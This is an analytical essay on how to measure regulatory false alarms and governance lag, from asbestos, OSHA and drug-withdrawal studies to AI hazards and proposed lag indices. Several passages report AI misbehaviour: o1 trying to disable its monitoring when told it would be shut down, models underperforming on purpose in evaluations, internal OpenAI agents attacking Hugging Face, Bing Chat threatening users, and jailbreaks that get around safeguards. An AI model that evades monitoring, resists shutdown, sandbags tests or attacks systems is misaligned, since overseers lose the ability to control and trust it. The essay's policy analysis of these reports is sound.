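Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false positives was not a reasonable argument against precaution. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, liked the idea of counting false positives but objected to their method. By Cox's account, Hansen and colleagues labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. They also took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil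 as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin were real. Criteria like these could class even a nonexistent risk as real, so the researchers would find few false positives even if there were many.

This is a serious objection to the third of cases that Hansen and colleagues classed as real, though it doesn't apply equally to all of them. For acid rain, they could point to harm that a federal research programme had found in sensitive high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. But the programme had found no known harm in most forests, so a critic could fairly call acid rain a real hazard that campaigners had overstated. The paper has no category for such hazards. It began with the worry that precaution leads regulators to regulate nonexistent risks and over-regulate minor ones, but its definition tests only for the first.

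The unresolved third raises a different problem, because it is hard to show that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Under a standard like that, a false alarm can stay "unresolved" for decades. If every unresolved case turned out to be a needless rule, there would be about 33 needless rules among the 88 cases instead of 4.

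Hansen and Tickner kept both the categories and the count of four in the 2013 volume. They suggested that a deliberate strategy by companies to discredit regulation could partly explain why there were so many mistaken claims of overreaction. That may account for some of the claims, but it doesn't answer Cox, who asked whether the researchers had judged them correctly.

### Why 4 in 88 is not an error rate

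The error rate of precaution is the number of needless precautionary measures divided by the number of all precautionary measures. Dividing 4 by 88 gives less than 5%, but this isn't that rate, because the 88 cases are accusations of overreaction, mostly from a few publications. Similarly, if 4 out of 88 complaints about wrongful convictions were upheld, we would learn something about the complaints but very little about how often courts convict innocent people.

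Some of the 88 cases don't belong in the calculation. No government stopped parents from having their children vaccinated with MMR, so that case can't count for or against precautionary rules. It was still a false alarm, and a study of how often warnings are wrong would need to include it. The list also leaves out every precautionary rule that no critic attacked, and some of those were probably needless too. A needless ban can be hard to detect, because it ends the exposure that researchers would need to study and gives them little reason to return to the subject.

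The largest problem is that most past regulators were not very precautionary. A government that waits 40 years for strong evidence will make few needless rules, because most false alarms will have been disproved by then. In the worked example, the governments could ignore all 40 false alarms and have no regulatory false positives, even though 40% of the warnings were wrong. A government that acted on weaker evidence would make more needless rules, but we can learn little from past rules about how many more.

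Hansen and Tickner's count shows that published lists of overreactions are unreliable. It doesn't support their claim that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, because nobody drew both kinds of case from the same list. Each book's authors picked cases that ended one way, so a reader of the 2001 volume would think that warnings are always right, and a reader of *Facts versus Fears* would think that they are nearly always wrong.

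Allan Mazur of Syracuse University started from a better list, one that could include both true and false warnings. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a notice of Mazur's book of that name, describes how he took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had identified, and judged which warnings had proved true. He used old cases because many had become easier to judge with time. But the list covered only alarms that had become public controversies, so it left out any that experts settled quietly or that everyone ignored.

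### A random sample of risks

The best attempt to avoid famous cases comes from a dispute about whether Europe or the United States regulates more strictly. The political scientist David Vogel argued that American rules were generally stricter until about 1990 and that European rules have been stricter since. His 2012 book, *The Politics of Precaution*, supports this with detailed case studies of subjects such as genetically modified food and chemicals.

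Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, had already tested an earlier version of this claim without choosing the cases themselves:

1. They gathered 403 published lists of risks, mostly from academic research on how people perceive danger. The lists had 11,992 entries.
2. They removed entries about other parts of the world and entries that no one could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. After merging duplicates they had 2,878 risks.
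3. They drew 100 of these at random.
4. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they gave each risk a score of +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or they couldn't tell. Two researchers scored each risk separately and then settled their differences.

The 2,878 risks are a *sampling frame*, the full list from which researchers draw cases by a rule fixed in advance. Building it took a full-time researcher and six part-time assistants about a year, and sorting the risks and scoring the sample took two more people another year. Having to do this much work probably explains why so many scholars pick their cases by hand.

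| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shifted towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shifted towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Moved back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

Averaged over all the risks and years, the difference in strictness between European and American rules was close to zero. By 2004 European rules were stricter by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. Only 5 of the 21 shifts towards greater European strictness were full reversals, in which the stricter rules were American at the start and European at the end.

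Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, compared these results with Vogel's. Where their own case studies covered the same hazards as his, the two sides differed only on mad cow disease. Both found Europe stricter since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, climate change and chemicals. They disagreed about the overall pattern mainly because they had looked at different cases. Vogel's reversal fairly describes several prominent hazards, but it appeared in only 5% of the random sample.

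Vogel replied that he had meant only important health and safety risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues therefore made a preliminary count of the risks in their sample that business had caused, directly or indirectly, and found at least 80. The same five reversals made up about 6% of them.

He also objects that the sample gives every risk equal weight, whether it kills thousands of people or almost nobody, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Wiener and colleagues answered that tobacco and fine-particle pollution, arguably the two most important hazards in either book, had moved towards greater American strictness. That is reasonable, but here they were relying on prominent examples themselves. A better test would weight all 100 risks by the harm they do, which would take far more work.

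The scoring also favoured a finding of no difference. The researchers found no information about rules for 12 of the 33 risks that they scored as equal throughout. Because more risks shifted towards Europe than towards the United States, Vogel may have been right about the direction of change but wrong about its size.

Random sampling can't correct gaps in the sampling frame, so a hazard that no scholar had listed could not enter Hammitt and colleagues' sample. They used sources in English, and about 65% of the original entries (7,758) were for the United States alone, compared with 1,712 for Europe.

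The project also did not measure governance lags. Hammitt and colleagues recorded when governments adopted rules, but did not try to date when people first became aware of each risk. Dating the first good evidence for 100 risks chosen at random from the 2,878 would be hard, especially because some, such as police work, are old dangers that never had an early warning.

### All of OSHA's finished rules

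Another way to avoid picking cases is to count every case of one kind. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 7 years and 9 months, with a range of 15 months to about 19 years.

| Finished in | Standards | Average time from start of work | Average time from proposal |
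|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 months | 30 months |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 months | 50 months |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 months | 36 months |
| All years, including one standard from 2010 | 58 | 93 months | 39 months |

OSHA's 1974 vinyl chloride rule took less time than any of these. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of the procedures that now slow OSHA down date from 1980 or later. Still, anyone who had used the vinyl chloride rule to predict how quickly OSHA would issue rules over the next three decades would have been badly wrong.

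A whole set also allows comparisons that a few famous cases don't. Congress or the courts had set a timetable for 9 of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, so the other 49 averaged about 100. Deadlines probably account for some of that gap but can't account for all of it, because statutes also excused at least three of the nine from certain procedures, such as inviting public comment on the proposal.

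GAO started counting when OSHA first announced in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that it was working on a standard. If there was no such announcement, GAO used the date the standard first appeared on OSHA's published agenda. Both dates are easy to find and hard to dispute, but counting from them leaves out the time between the first good evidence and OSHA's decision to begin.

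That missing time can be longer than the rest. OSHA had been working since 1997 on a new standard for silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, that the process had really begun with a limit recommended in 1974, and that a rule would come no earlier than 2015. If it came that year, the lag would be 18 years counted from 1997, the kind of start date GAO uses, and 41 years counted from the recommendation.

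The silica standard is not among the 58 because OSHA had not finished it. The standards on beryllium, begun in 2000, and on walking and working surfaces, begun in 2003, are missing for the same reason. Each was an *open case*, with a start date but no end point yet. Leaving out open cases makes an agency look faster than it is, because the slowest rules are the most likely to be unfinished at the time of the count.

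Leaving out unfinished standards may explain part of the apparent improvement after the 1990s. Adding the three unfinished standards to the ten from the 2000s, at the ages they had reached by the end of 2010, would raise the average from 91 months to about 98. All three were still unfinished in 2012, so those ages understate their full delays. The average also excludes hazards on which OSHA never began work, where the lag may be longest.

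### Withdrawn drugs

Medicines provide a much larger set of cases. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, listed drugs that companies or regulators had taken off the market because of suspected side effects. They searched World Health Organization records, regulators' websites, reference books and medical journals for withdrawals from 1950 to 2014. The median time from the first published report of a side effect to the first withdrawal in any country was 6 years. For the middle half of the drugs, the gap was between 1 and 15 years.

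The study avoids the bias towards famous disasters, since most of the 462 drugs are little known. But every one of them was withdrawn, so the researchers still selected on the outcome. Fewer than 2% of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn. The study therefore leaves out most reports of side effects, after which regulators added a warning to the label, did nothing, or decided that the drug was not to blame.

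The list probably includes some false alarms, unlike the 2001 volume of *Late lessons*. For 71% of the drugs, the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients. A patient who falls ill after taking a drug may have fallen ill anyway. The list also includes drugs that later returned to the market. A short lag for one of these could mean that regulators were prompt or hasty.

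The measured lag also depends on how the researchers chose its start and end points. For the start, they took drugs already known to have been withdrawn and searched backwards for the earliest report of the problem, so a case that seemed unremarkable at the time can count as the first warning. For the end, they used the first withdrawal in any country. This understates the delay elsewhere, because 179 of the drugs were withdrawn in only one country and just 43 were withdrawn worldwide.

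Selection also complicates any claim that regulators have become faster. For drugs launched after 1960, the median lag was 3 years, half the figure for the whole list. However, a drug launched in 2005 could be on the list only if it had been withdrawn by the end of 2014, so its lag could be no more than nine years, while a drug launched in 1965 could have a lag of nearly fifty. Recent drugs with long lags are missing because they haven't been withdrawn yet, so lags should appear to shrink for newer drugs even if regulators never improved. Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall among drugs launched after 1960, which is more discouraging than it looks because selection alone should have produced one.

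### A register of warnings

The remaining approach is to list warnings before anyone knows how they will turn out. The FDA does this for drugs by publishing, every three months, the possible serious risks that its staff have identified from reports of side effects. It adds the outcomes later. The January to March 2022 edition of its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* lists accidental exposure of children to Addyi, a prescription drug. By October 2025 the FDA had added its decision that no action was necessary. A history of drug disasters would leave this case out, but any estimate of how often warnings lead to action has to include it.

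Meera Dhodapkar of Yale and colleagues followed the register in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022). They took all the potential signals that the FDA had reported from 2008 to 2019 and checked what had become of them by December 2021. HealthDay (2022), a medical news service, gives the totals as percentages, which work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome by December 2021 | Signals | Share of all 603 |
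|---|---|---|
| The FDA took regulatory action | 322 | 53% |
| The FDA decided against action | 91 | 15% |
| No decision yet | 190 | 32% |

Of the signals the FDA had resolved, 78% led to action. The share for all 603 signals will be 53% if none of the open cases leads to action and 85% if all of them do. The open cases may differ from the resolved ones, for example because the evidence is weaker or the drug is harder to replace.

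A register shows what officials did about each warning, so the 78% is not the share of warnings that were correct. Whether a warning was right has to be checked separately. Dhodapkar's team checked a group of signals from 2014 and 2015 against other research and found that published studies supported only about a third of the FDA's actions (Schneider, 2022, *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions*). Public assessments from the Sentinel Initiative, the FDA's own system for monitoring drug safety, supported none. The team thought that the FDA was either using unpublished evidence or acting without a thorough enough evaluation. Likewise, a decision not to act doesn't prove that a drug was safe.

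The result also depends on how strong a suspicion must be before it goes on the list. Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, followed 172 signals that European regulators evaluated between 2012 and 2016. They say that only a few of the many potential signals are side effects that require regulatory action. This is compatible with the FDA's 78%, because most first suspicions about a drug come to nothing, and the FDA's register includes only those that staff have decided to publish. Anyone who sets up a register of AI warnings will also have to choose an entry rule, and a strict one will make the warnings look more reliable by leaving out the weak ones.

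## What counts as credible evidence of an AI hazard?

Some researchers would accept a sound argument that an AI system could become dangerous, while others want to see that it has hurt people. The kinds of evidence in between form a rough ladder:

1. **Theoretical argument.** Someone reasons from how a system works to a harm it could cause.
2. **Laboratory demonstration.** Researchers get a model to behave harmfully in a scenario they have built.
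3. **Evaluation of a deployed model.** Testers measure what a model already in use can do.
4. **Documented incident.** The behaviour occurs outside a planned test.
5. **Measured harm across a population.** Researchers show how many people it has hurt, and how badly.

These rungs describe the kind of evidence, while the European Environment Agency's levels of proof describe its strength. Evidence on a higher rung isn't always stronger. For example, Molina and Rowland's chemistry was stronger evidence against CFCs than Murray's single patient was against asbestos.

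### One hazard on the ladder

The start date of governance lag can shift by many years depending on the level of evidence required. One example is the hazard of AI systems acting outside human control. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took great care, a machine pursuing almost any goal would resist being turned off and would try to break into other machines.

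*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory demonstration from December 2024 involving OpenAI's o1 model. Testers led the model to expect that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. In 5% of these tests, it tried to disable the monitoring. In late February 2025, OpenAI gave a system that customers could already use a "Medium" risk rating for autonomy, meaning its capacity to operate without human oversight.

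In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*.

Suppose a government brought a rule on this hazard into force on 1 January 2027:

| Evidence threshold | Finding that meets it | Lag to the imaginary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Omohundro's paper, 2008 | About 19 years |
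| Laboratory demonstration | Tests of o1, December 2024 | About 2 years |
| Evaluation of a deployed model | OpenAI's autonomy rating, February 2025 | 1 year 10 months |
| Documented incident | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Measured harm across a population | None yet | The rule comes first |

These may not be the earliest findings of each kind, and an earlier one would lengthen the lag.

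Research on AI's effect on jobs has come closer to the top rung. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, but no effect on total employment. For scams and fake sexual images, it reports plenty of documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. A hazard can therefore hurt people for years and stay on the fourth rung because nobody systematically collects that data.

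### How far can tests be trusted?

The US government has already acted because of what models might be able to do. In 2026 it asked OpenAI to limit an early release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while it assessed the model, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. It had earlier asked Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to restrict two models over their hacking ability. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House is not publishing its framework for evaluating the most capable models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how worrying a result must be before officials step in.

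Tests can make an AI model look more or less capable than it is. Many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, use multiple-choice questions that a model can answer by shortcuts, which inflates its score. But models have also underperformed on purpose in experiments, and they increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Benchmarks can also fail to detect unreliable models. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models.

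Some evaluations fail to rule out a hazard without showing that it exists. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OSHA used similar reasoning for its vinyl chloride limit. An evaluation result of this kind could give reasonable grounds for concern, but it would not meet a stricter threshold.

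### How much evidence should come before a rule?

In September 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers wrote in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They reasoned that a major law might do more harm than good if its drafters didn't understand the risks it was meant to address.

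They also called for research on *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. Marginal risk is worth studying, but requiring proof of it would raise the threshold, as the Supreme Court's benzene ruling did. Showing that a model gives out dangerous instructions would not be enough if people can already find the same ones with a search engine.

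Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is skewed, so a very high standard of evidence will keep missing certain hazards.

Casper and colleagues first criticize what companies choose to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, which sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft patched the problem but, according to the researchers, never published a report on the choices that had led to it, so other developers could not learn much from the episode.

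Microsoft's silence was not unusual. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues use in the California report, scored 14 major developers on how much they told the public. They averaged 34% for training data, 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. The last category covers information that someone would need to measure harm across a population. Companies can have good reasons to withhold information, such as security and trade secrets.

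Companies also have a reason not to record dangers at all. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help the other side in court. Historians of asbestos and tobacco learned a great deal from company files. If AI developers follow that advice, future researchers will find it harder to establish when a company first knew of a hazard.

The second complaint is that researchers study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to stop a language model from making openly hostile statements about a group, for example, but subtler bias persists in the words the model associates with that group. Policymakers seem to overlook some harms too. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy, found that official reports focused on AI harms to individuals and paid less attention to systemic harms.

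The evidence that reaches regulators also depends on who sends it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to US agencies, contrasts "issue advocates", who offer evidence for a policy they already favour, with "honest brokers", who offer evidence that widens the policy options.

Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should first pass rules that produce evidence. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from *process* rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They list 15 process rules for AI, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They accept that limited understanding can justify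 postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules.

### What is wrong with each answer?

A high standard of evidence works badly when the companies that would face the rule also hold the evidence, as they did with leaded gasoline. A developer could delay a rule by publishing less. The 2024 article recommends more research and monitoring, but it gives regulators no clear role in obtaining evidence that companies don't publish. The standard also leaves "high" undefined, so two researchers could apply it to the same hazard and choose start dates years apart.

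It also offers little protection against a hazard whose first clear sign is a disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues point out that engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of this record.

Their own argument has a different weakness, because people can use it to explain away any lack of evidence. If researchers find no sign of a hazard, someone can always reply that companies are hiding it or that nobody has learned to measure it, whether the hazard is real or a false alarm.

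Casper and colleagues recommend only process rules, which cost less than bans if the hazard turns out not to exist. They note that leading developers have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list, such as risk assessments. This is less reassuring for smaller firms, which made no such promises and have fewer staff to do the paperwork. Governments can also neglect to collect evidence, as American officials did with leaded gasoline after 1926, and collecting it doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

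Casper and colleagues also object that the 2024 article did not list the industry ties of five of the 17 researchers who wrote it. It should have listed them, but those ties have no bearing on whether a hasty law could do harm.

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want more evidence, and neither wants heavy restrictions based on a guess. They differ mainly on whether governments should force companies to supply that evidence.

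Agreeing on the response in advance is one way to narrow the gap. An article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, suggests *tripwires*, restrictions that take effect only once a model shows a particular dangerous capability. For example, if a model could give useful advice on making a weapon, its developer could release it only after showing that a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice. A tripwire sets the evidence threshold before anyone knows the outcome, which would also protect a start date from hindsight bias. But it relies on testers to notice the capability, and a model that underperforms in tests could fail to trigger it.

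### California's use of history

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in September 2024, and that month asked three scholars to advise the state on AI. Bommasani was one of two lead writers of their final report, published in June 2025. Besides observed harm, Bommasani and colleagues accept as evidence comparisons with past technologies, computer models and simulations, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail.

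They argue that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. That is true, but the prediction rests on physics that scientists have tested thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the science of AI is much less mature. The example therefore shows that a prediction can be good evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular AI prediction is.

They draw their main lessons from three histories:

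- **The internet.** Its designers built it for a small, trusted community. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by 1976, and in 1988 a graduate student's runaway program infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. By the time the internet was a commercial network, the flaws were hard to remove, so the lesson is to build safety in early.
- **Tobacco.** Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they emphasised uncertainty in public. From this the report argues for disclosure, and for independent checks on what companies disclose.
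- **Fossil fuels.** ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy, but the company called such projections speculative. The report takes this as support for both outside assessment and simulation.

Shorter accounts of pesticides, building codes and seat belts show industries that carried on successfully under regulation.

Bommasani and colleagues used newspapers, journal articles and government papers from the time, which helps guard against hindsight bias. But the three main histories all involve dangers that turned out to be real, so they have the same selection on the outcome as the European Environment Agency's first volume. ExxonMobil's projections are famous partly because they were right. A fair test of simulation as evidence would also count forecasts of disasters that didn't happen. The histories make a good case for getting information out of companies,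 but they can't show how often a warning about AI is likely to be correct.

The report says that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown even since its draft of March 2025. Some of the findings it cites to support this are from February, before the draft. But in April OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

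### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the *evidence dilemma*. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The American ban on CFC sprays shows that a government facing this dilemma can reasonably act on a prediction. Scientists can also use predictions to decide what to look for. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Oreskes and Conway as saying that early predictions about ozone and global warming motivated people to check for damage. Arguments like Omohundro's can also give researchers a specific behaviour to test for, such as resisting shutdown.

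The comparison with CFCs fails because AI models keep changing. The best ones improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. The developer may have replaced a model by the time officials have weighed a finding about it.

Reassuring evidence goes out of date too. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control, based on research published before December 2025. The attack on Hugging Face came five months after that judgement. It doesn't prove them wrong, because by escaping control they meant that no one had a clear way to regain it. But a regulator relying on their judgement in August 2026 would have needed to check whether it still held.

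AI companies can argue that a study of last year's model doesn't apply to the current one, much as asbestos managers could point to changes in their factories. New tests may take only weeks, but a company could release another model before officials have considered the results.

Sometimes the company will be right, because a developer can fix a fault before any government makes a rule about it. Some fixes are more complete than others. Many leading models now resist most of the older *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but people keep finding new ones. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Releasing a safer version also doesn't fix copies of an older model whose weights the developer has released.

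A fix can also make it unclear when a governance lag ends. If a researcher records the 2023 hazard as "Bing Chat threatens its users", Microsoft's patch largely ended it and left little for a government to regulate. If the researcher records it as "chatbots can threaten their users", the patch dealt with only one product, and the lag continues until a rule covers the others.

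## How long have AI hazards waited for rules so far?

US regulators declared robocalls with cloned voices illegal 18 days after a well-known case in January 2024. The European Union's main duties on AI hiring tools will apply from December 2027, more than nine years after reporters described a biased tool. At least one researcher has published an average governance lag for AI, but with lags this different, any average depends heavily on which hazards and rules it includes.

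### The Governance Lag Index

Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, proposes an index that records four dates for each way an AI system can fail:

1. **Documentation.** Someone first describes the failure from evidence, in a peer-reviewed paper or a database of software weaknesses.
2. **Framework.** A body publishes non-binding guidance on it.
3. **Enactment.** A legislature passes a law.
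4. **Enforcement.** A regulator gains the practical power to fine someone or stop the product.

The index is the sum of the three gaps between them:

(framework − documentation) + (enactment − framework) + (enforcement − enactment)

The framework and enactment dates cancel in the total because each is added once and subtracted once. The total is therefore the enforcement date minus the documentation date, which is the same as an ordinary governance lag. If one country publishes guidance after one year and another after four, and both start enforcing a law after five, both score five years. The separate stages would show how long each step took.

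Wedd concludes that AI's lag is far longer than those of other dangerous industries. Three of the comparisons show why this doesn't follow:

| Failure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | First fatal crash, October 2018 | Worldwide grounding, March 2019 | 4.5 months |
| Three Mile Island nuclear plant | Partial meltdown, March 1979 | Shutdown of the plant's other reactor, July 1979 | 4 months |
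| Prompt injection, a security weakness in language models | First paper, September 2022 | Not yet | Over 40 months by March 2026 |

The aviation and nuclear lags are counted from an accident, but the AI lag is counted from a research paper. Nuclear engineers also had warnings before their accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, much as one later did at Three Mile Island, and counting from then would make the nuclear lag nearly two years. The AI lag could instead be counted from the first documented case of this kind in a product people were using, which Wedd dates to January 2025. By that count, the lag was 14 months when Wedd's paper came out.

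The end points don't match either. The aviation lag ended when authorities used existing powers to ground one aircraft type, whereas the AI lag continues until some government enforces a law specifically requiring protection against this one weakness. The nuclear row also doesn't follow the index's own formula. It uses the official report of October 1979 as the documentation, but the shutdown used as the end point came three months earlier, so the formula would give a lag of minus three months.

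Wedd calls the index a proposal that needs further validation. It is part of a project named Failure-First, which states on its site that its research informs its commercial services, so the project has some commercial interest in a worrying result. Failure-First's *Governance Lag Index*, which presented the first version of the data, covered ten events and warned that this was too few for statistical conclusions.

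A later version had 90 events, and Failure-First reported that only 9 of them had reached enforcement. The median for those nine was 2,032 days, about five and a half years, but it is weak evidence about the 81 cases that were still open. Failure-First compared this median with 12 to 36 months for aviation, which is roughly how long a new aircraft type takes to get approval. The public can't fly on the aircraft during that time, whereas people are exposed to a hazard throughout a governance lag.

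The newest version has 133 entries but no count of open cases, so 81 of 90 is the last full count. It also has errors that anyone quoting it should know about:

- Failure-First calls prompt injection the only fully computable case, with a lag of 1,421 days, but measures it to enforcement that was still "pending". The ten-event version gave the same 1,421 days as the wait for non-binding guidance, which the 90-event version put at 136 days.
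- Its longest "completed" lag, 3,362 days for a flaw in image recognition, ends at voluntary guidance from a US standards agency. Nobody can enforce that.
- It dates the European Union's first AI bans to February 2026. The 90-event version had them in February 2025, which is correct.

The count of open cases is more useful than the averages because it doesn't require an accurate final date. However, the count is affected by which failures Wedd chose to list, and many of those are narrow technical weaknesses that a legislature would never name in a statute.

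### Liu's three lags and Gwern's estimates

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the delay differently. The paper is about robots and other AI systems with bodies, and their effects on work. *Observational lag* is the time until officials can reliably see where the machines are used and what they change. *Institutional lag* is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. *Distributive lag* is the time until support reaches the workers or regions that lose out.

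The three lags shouldn't be added together, because they answer separate questions and can overlap. The observational lag is the most useful of them because it measures the years before anyone collected evidence, which a governance lag leaves out. Liu also asks what share of the machines the official figures cover. That share matters because a government could respond promptly to every problem it sees and still miss most problems.

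Liu's end point is generous, though, because the opening of a formal regulatory review ends the institutional lag, just as a new enforceable duty, a funded support scheme or help that reaches people would. By that standard, Britain's response to asbestos arguably arrived in March 1928, when the Factory Department began its inquiry, four years before any factory had to control its dust. Liu does exclude public statements and preliminary consultations, which would otherwise end many lags.

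The essayist Gwern gave rougher figures in notes from June 2013, which appear in *Regulatory lags for New Technology*. Gwern put the lag at about 30 years for computer hacking, more than 6 for self-driving cars and more than 5 for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second.

The hacking estimate starts in the mid-1960s, when enthusiasts learned to manipulate the telephone network. Congress passed the main American statutes in 1986 and 1987, and Gwern dates serious enforcement to a Secret Service operation in 1990. Those dates give a lag of 20 to 25 years, so the estimate of 30 is a little high.

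High-frequency trading became possible in 1998, grew quickly from 2005 and became notorious on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission issued rules to halt trading in a share whose price moved 10% in five minutes. The rules came 35 days after the crash and 12 years after the trading became possible. Gwern counted neither lag, because the rules did little to restrain the traders and nothing stronger looked likely. The figure of "more than 5 years" is therefore how long the case had been open so far.

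Gwern mostly measured lag from when a technology became feasible, which can be before anyone has shown that it is dangerous, as with fast trading in 1998. Gwern inferred that AI could advance enormously over half a decade or more without meaningful political control. Three hand-picked cases can't establish that, but they suggest that a response within a year or two would be unusual for software.

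### Seven hazards

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks from published classifications, sorts them into seven domains. The seven hazards below, one from each domain, cover different kinds of risk. However, they are well-known examples rather than a random sample, so their average lag would mean little.

For every hazard except job loss, the start date marks a widely reported case outside a planned test, which is a documented incident on the evidence ladder.

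**Biased hiring tools** (discrimination and toxicity). In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Illinois regulated AI analysis of video interviews from January 2020, but only required employers to explain the system and get the applicant's consent. New York City required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and began enforcing the rule in July 2023. State auditors later reviewed 32 companies that the city had checked and found at least 17 possible breaches, where the city had found one. From January 2026 Illinois also banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

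In Europe, the AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, so their makers must manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It delayed the duties for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The duties for AI inside products such as machinery now start on 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives a standards committee time to finish the technical standards that will tell firms how to comply.

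An end date of August 2026 for the European lag would have been wrong by 16 months. The Act had been in force for two years by then, so its entry into force is a poor end point for this hazard.

**Face-image scraping** (privacy and security). The *New York Times* revealed in January 2020 that Clearview AI had copied about three billion photographs from websites to build a face-search tool for police. Illinois had required consent for collecting face scans since 2008. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under that law in May 2020, and a settlement in May 2022 barred the company from selling its database to most private firms nationwide.

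Italy fined Clearview €20 million in early 2022 under the EU's data protection law, which had applied since 2018. Greece, France and the Netherlands later issued fines as large or larger. The AI Act has banned untargeted scraping for face databases since February 2025. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that European authorities have power over it, so it isn't clear how much effect these rules have had.

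**Cloned-voice robocalls (misinformation).** On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" covered AI voices. It fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million that September.

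The lag could also start earlier, in 2019, when newspapers reported that criminals had used a cloned voice to trick an energy company's manager into sending them about €220,000. That would make the lag to the FCC's ruling four and a half years. But the criminals called one person, and the 1991 law is mainly about automated calls to many people.

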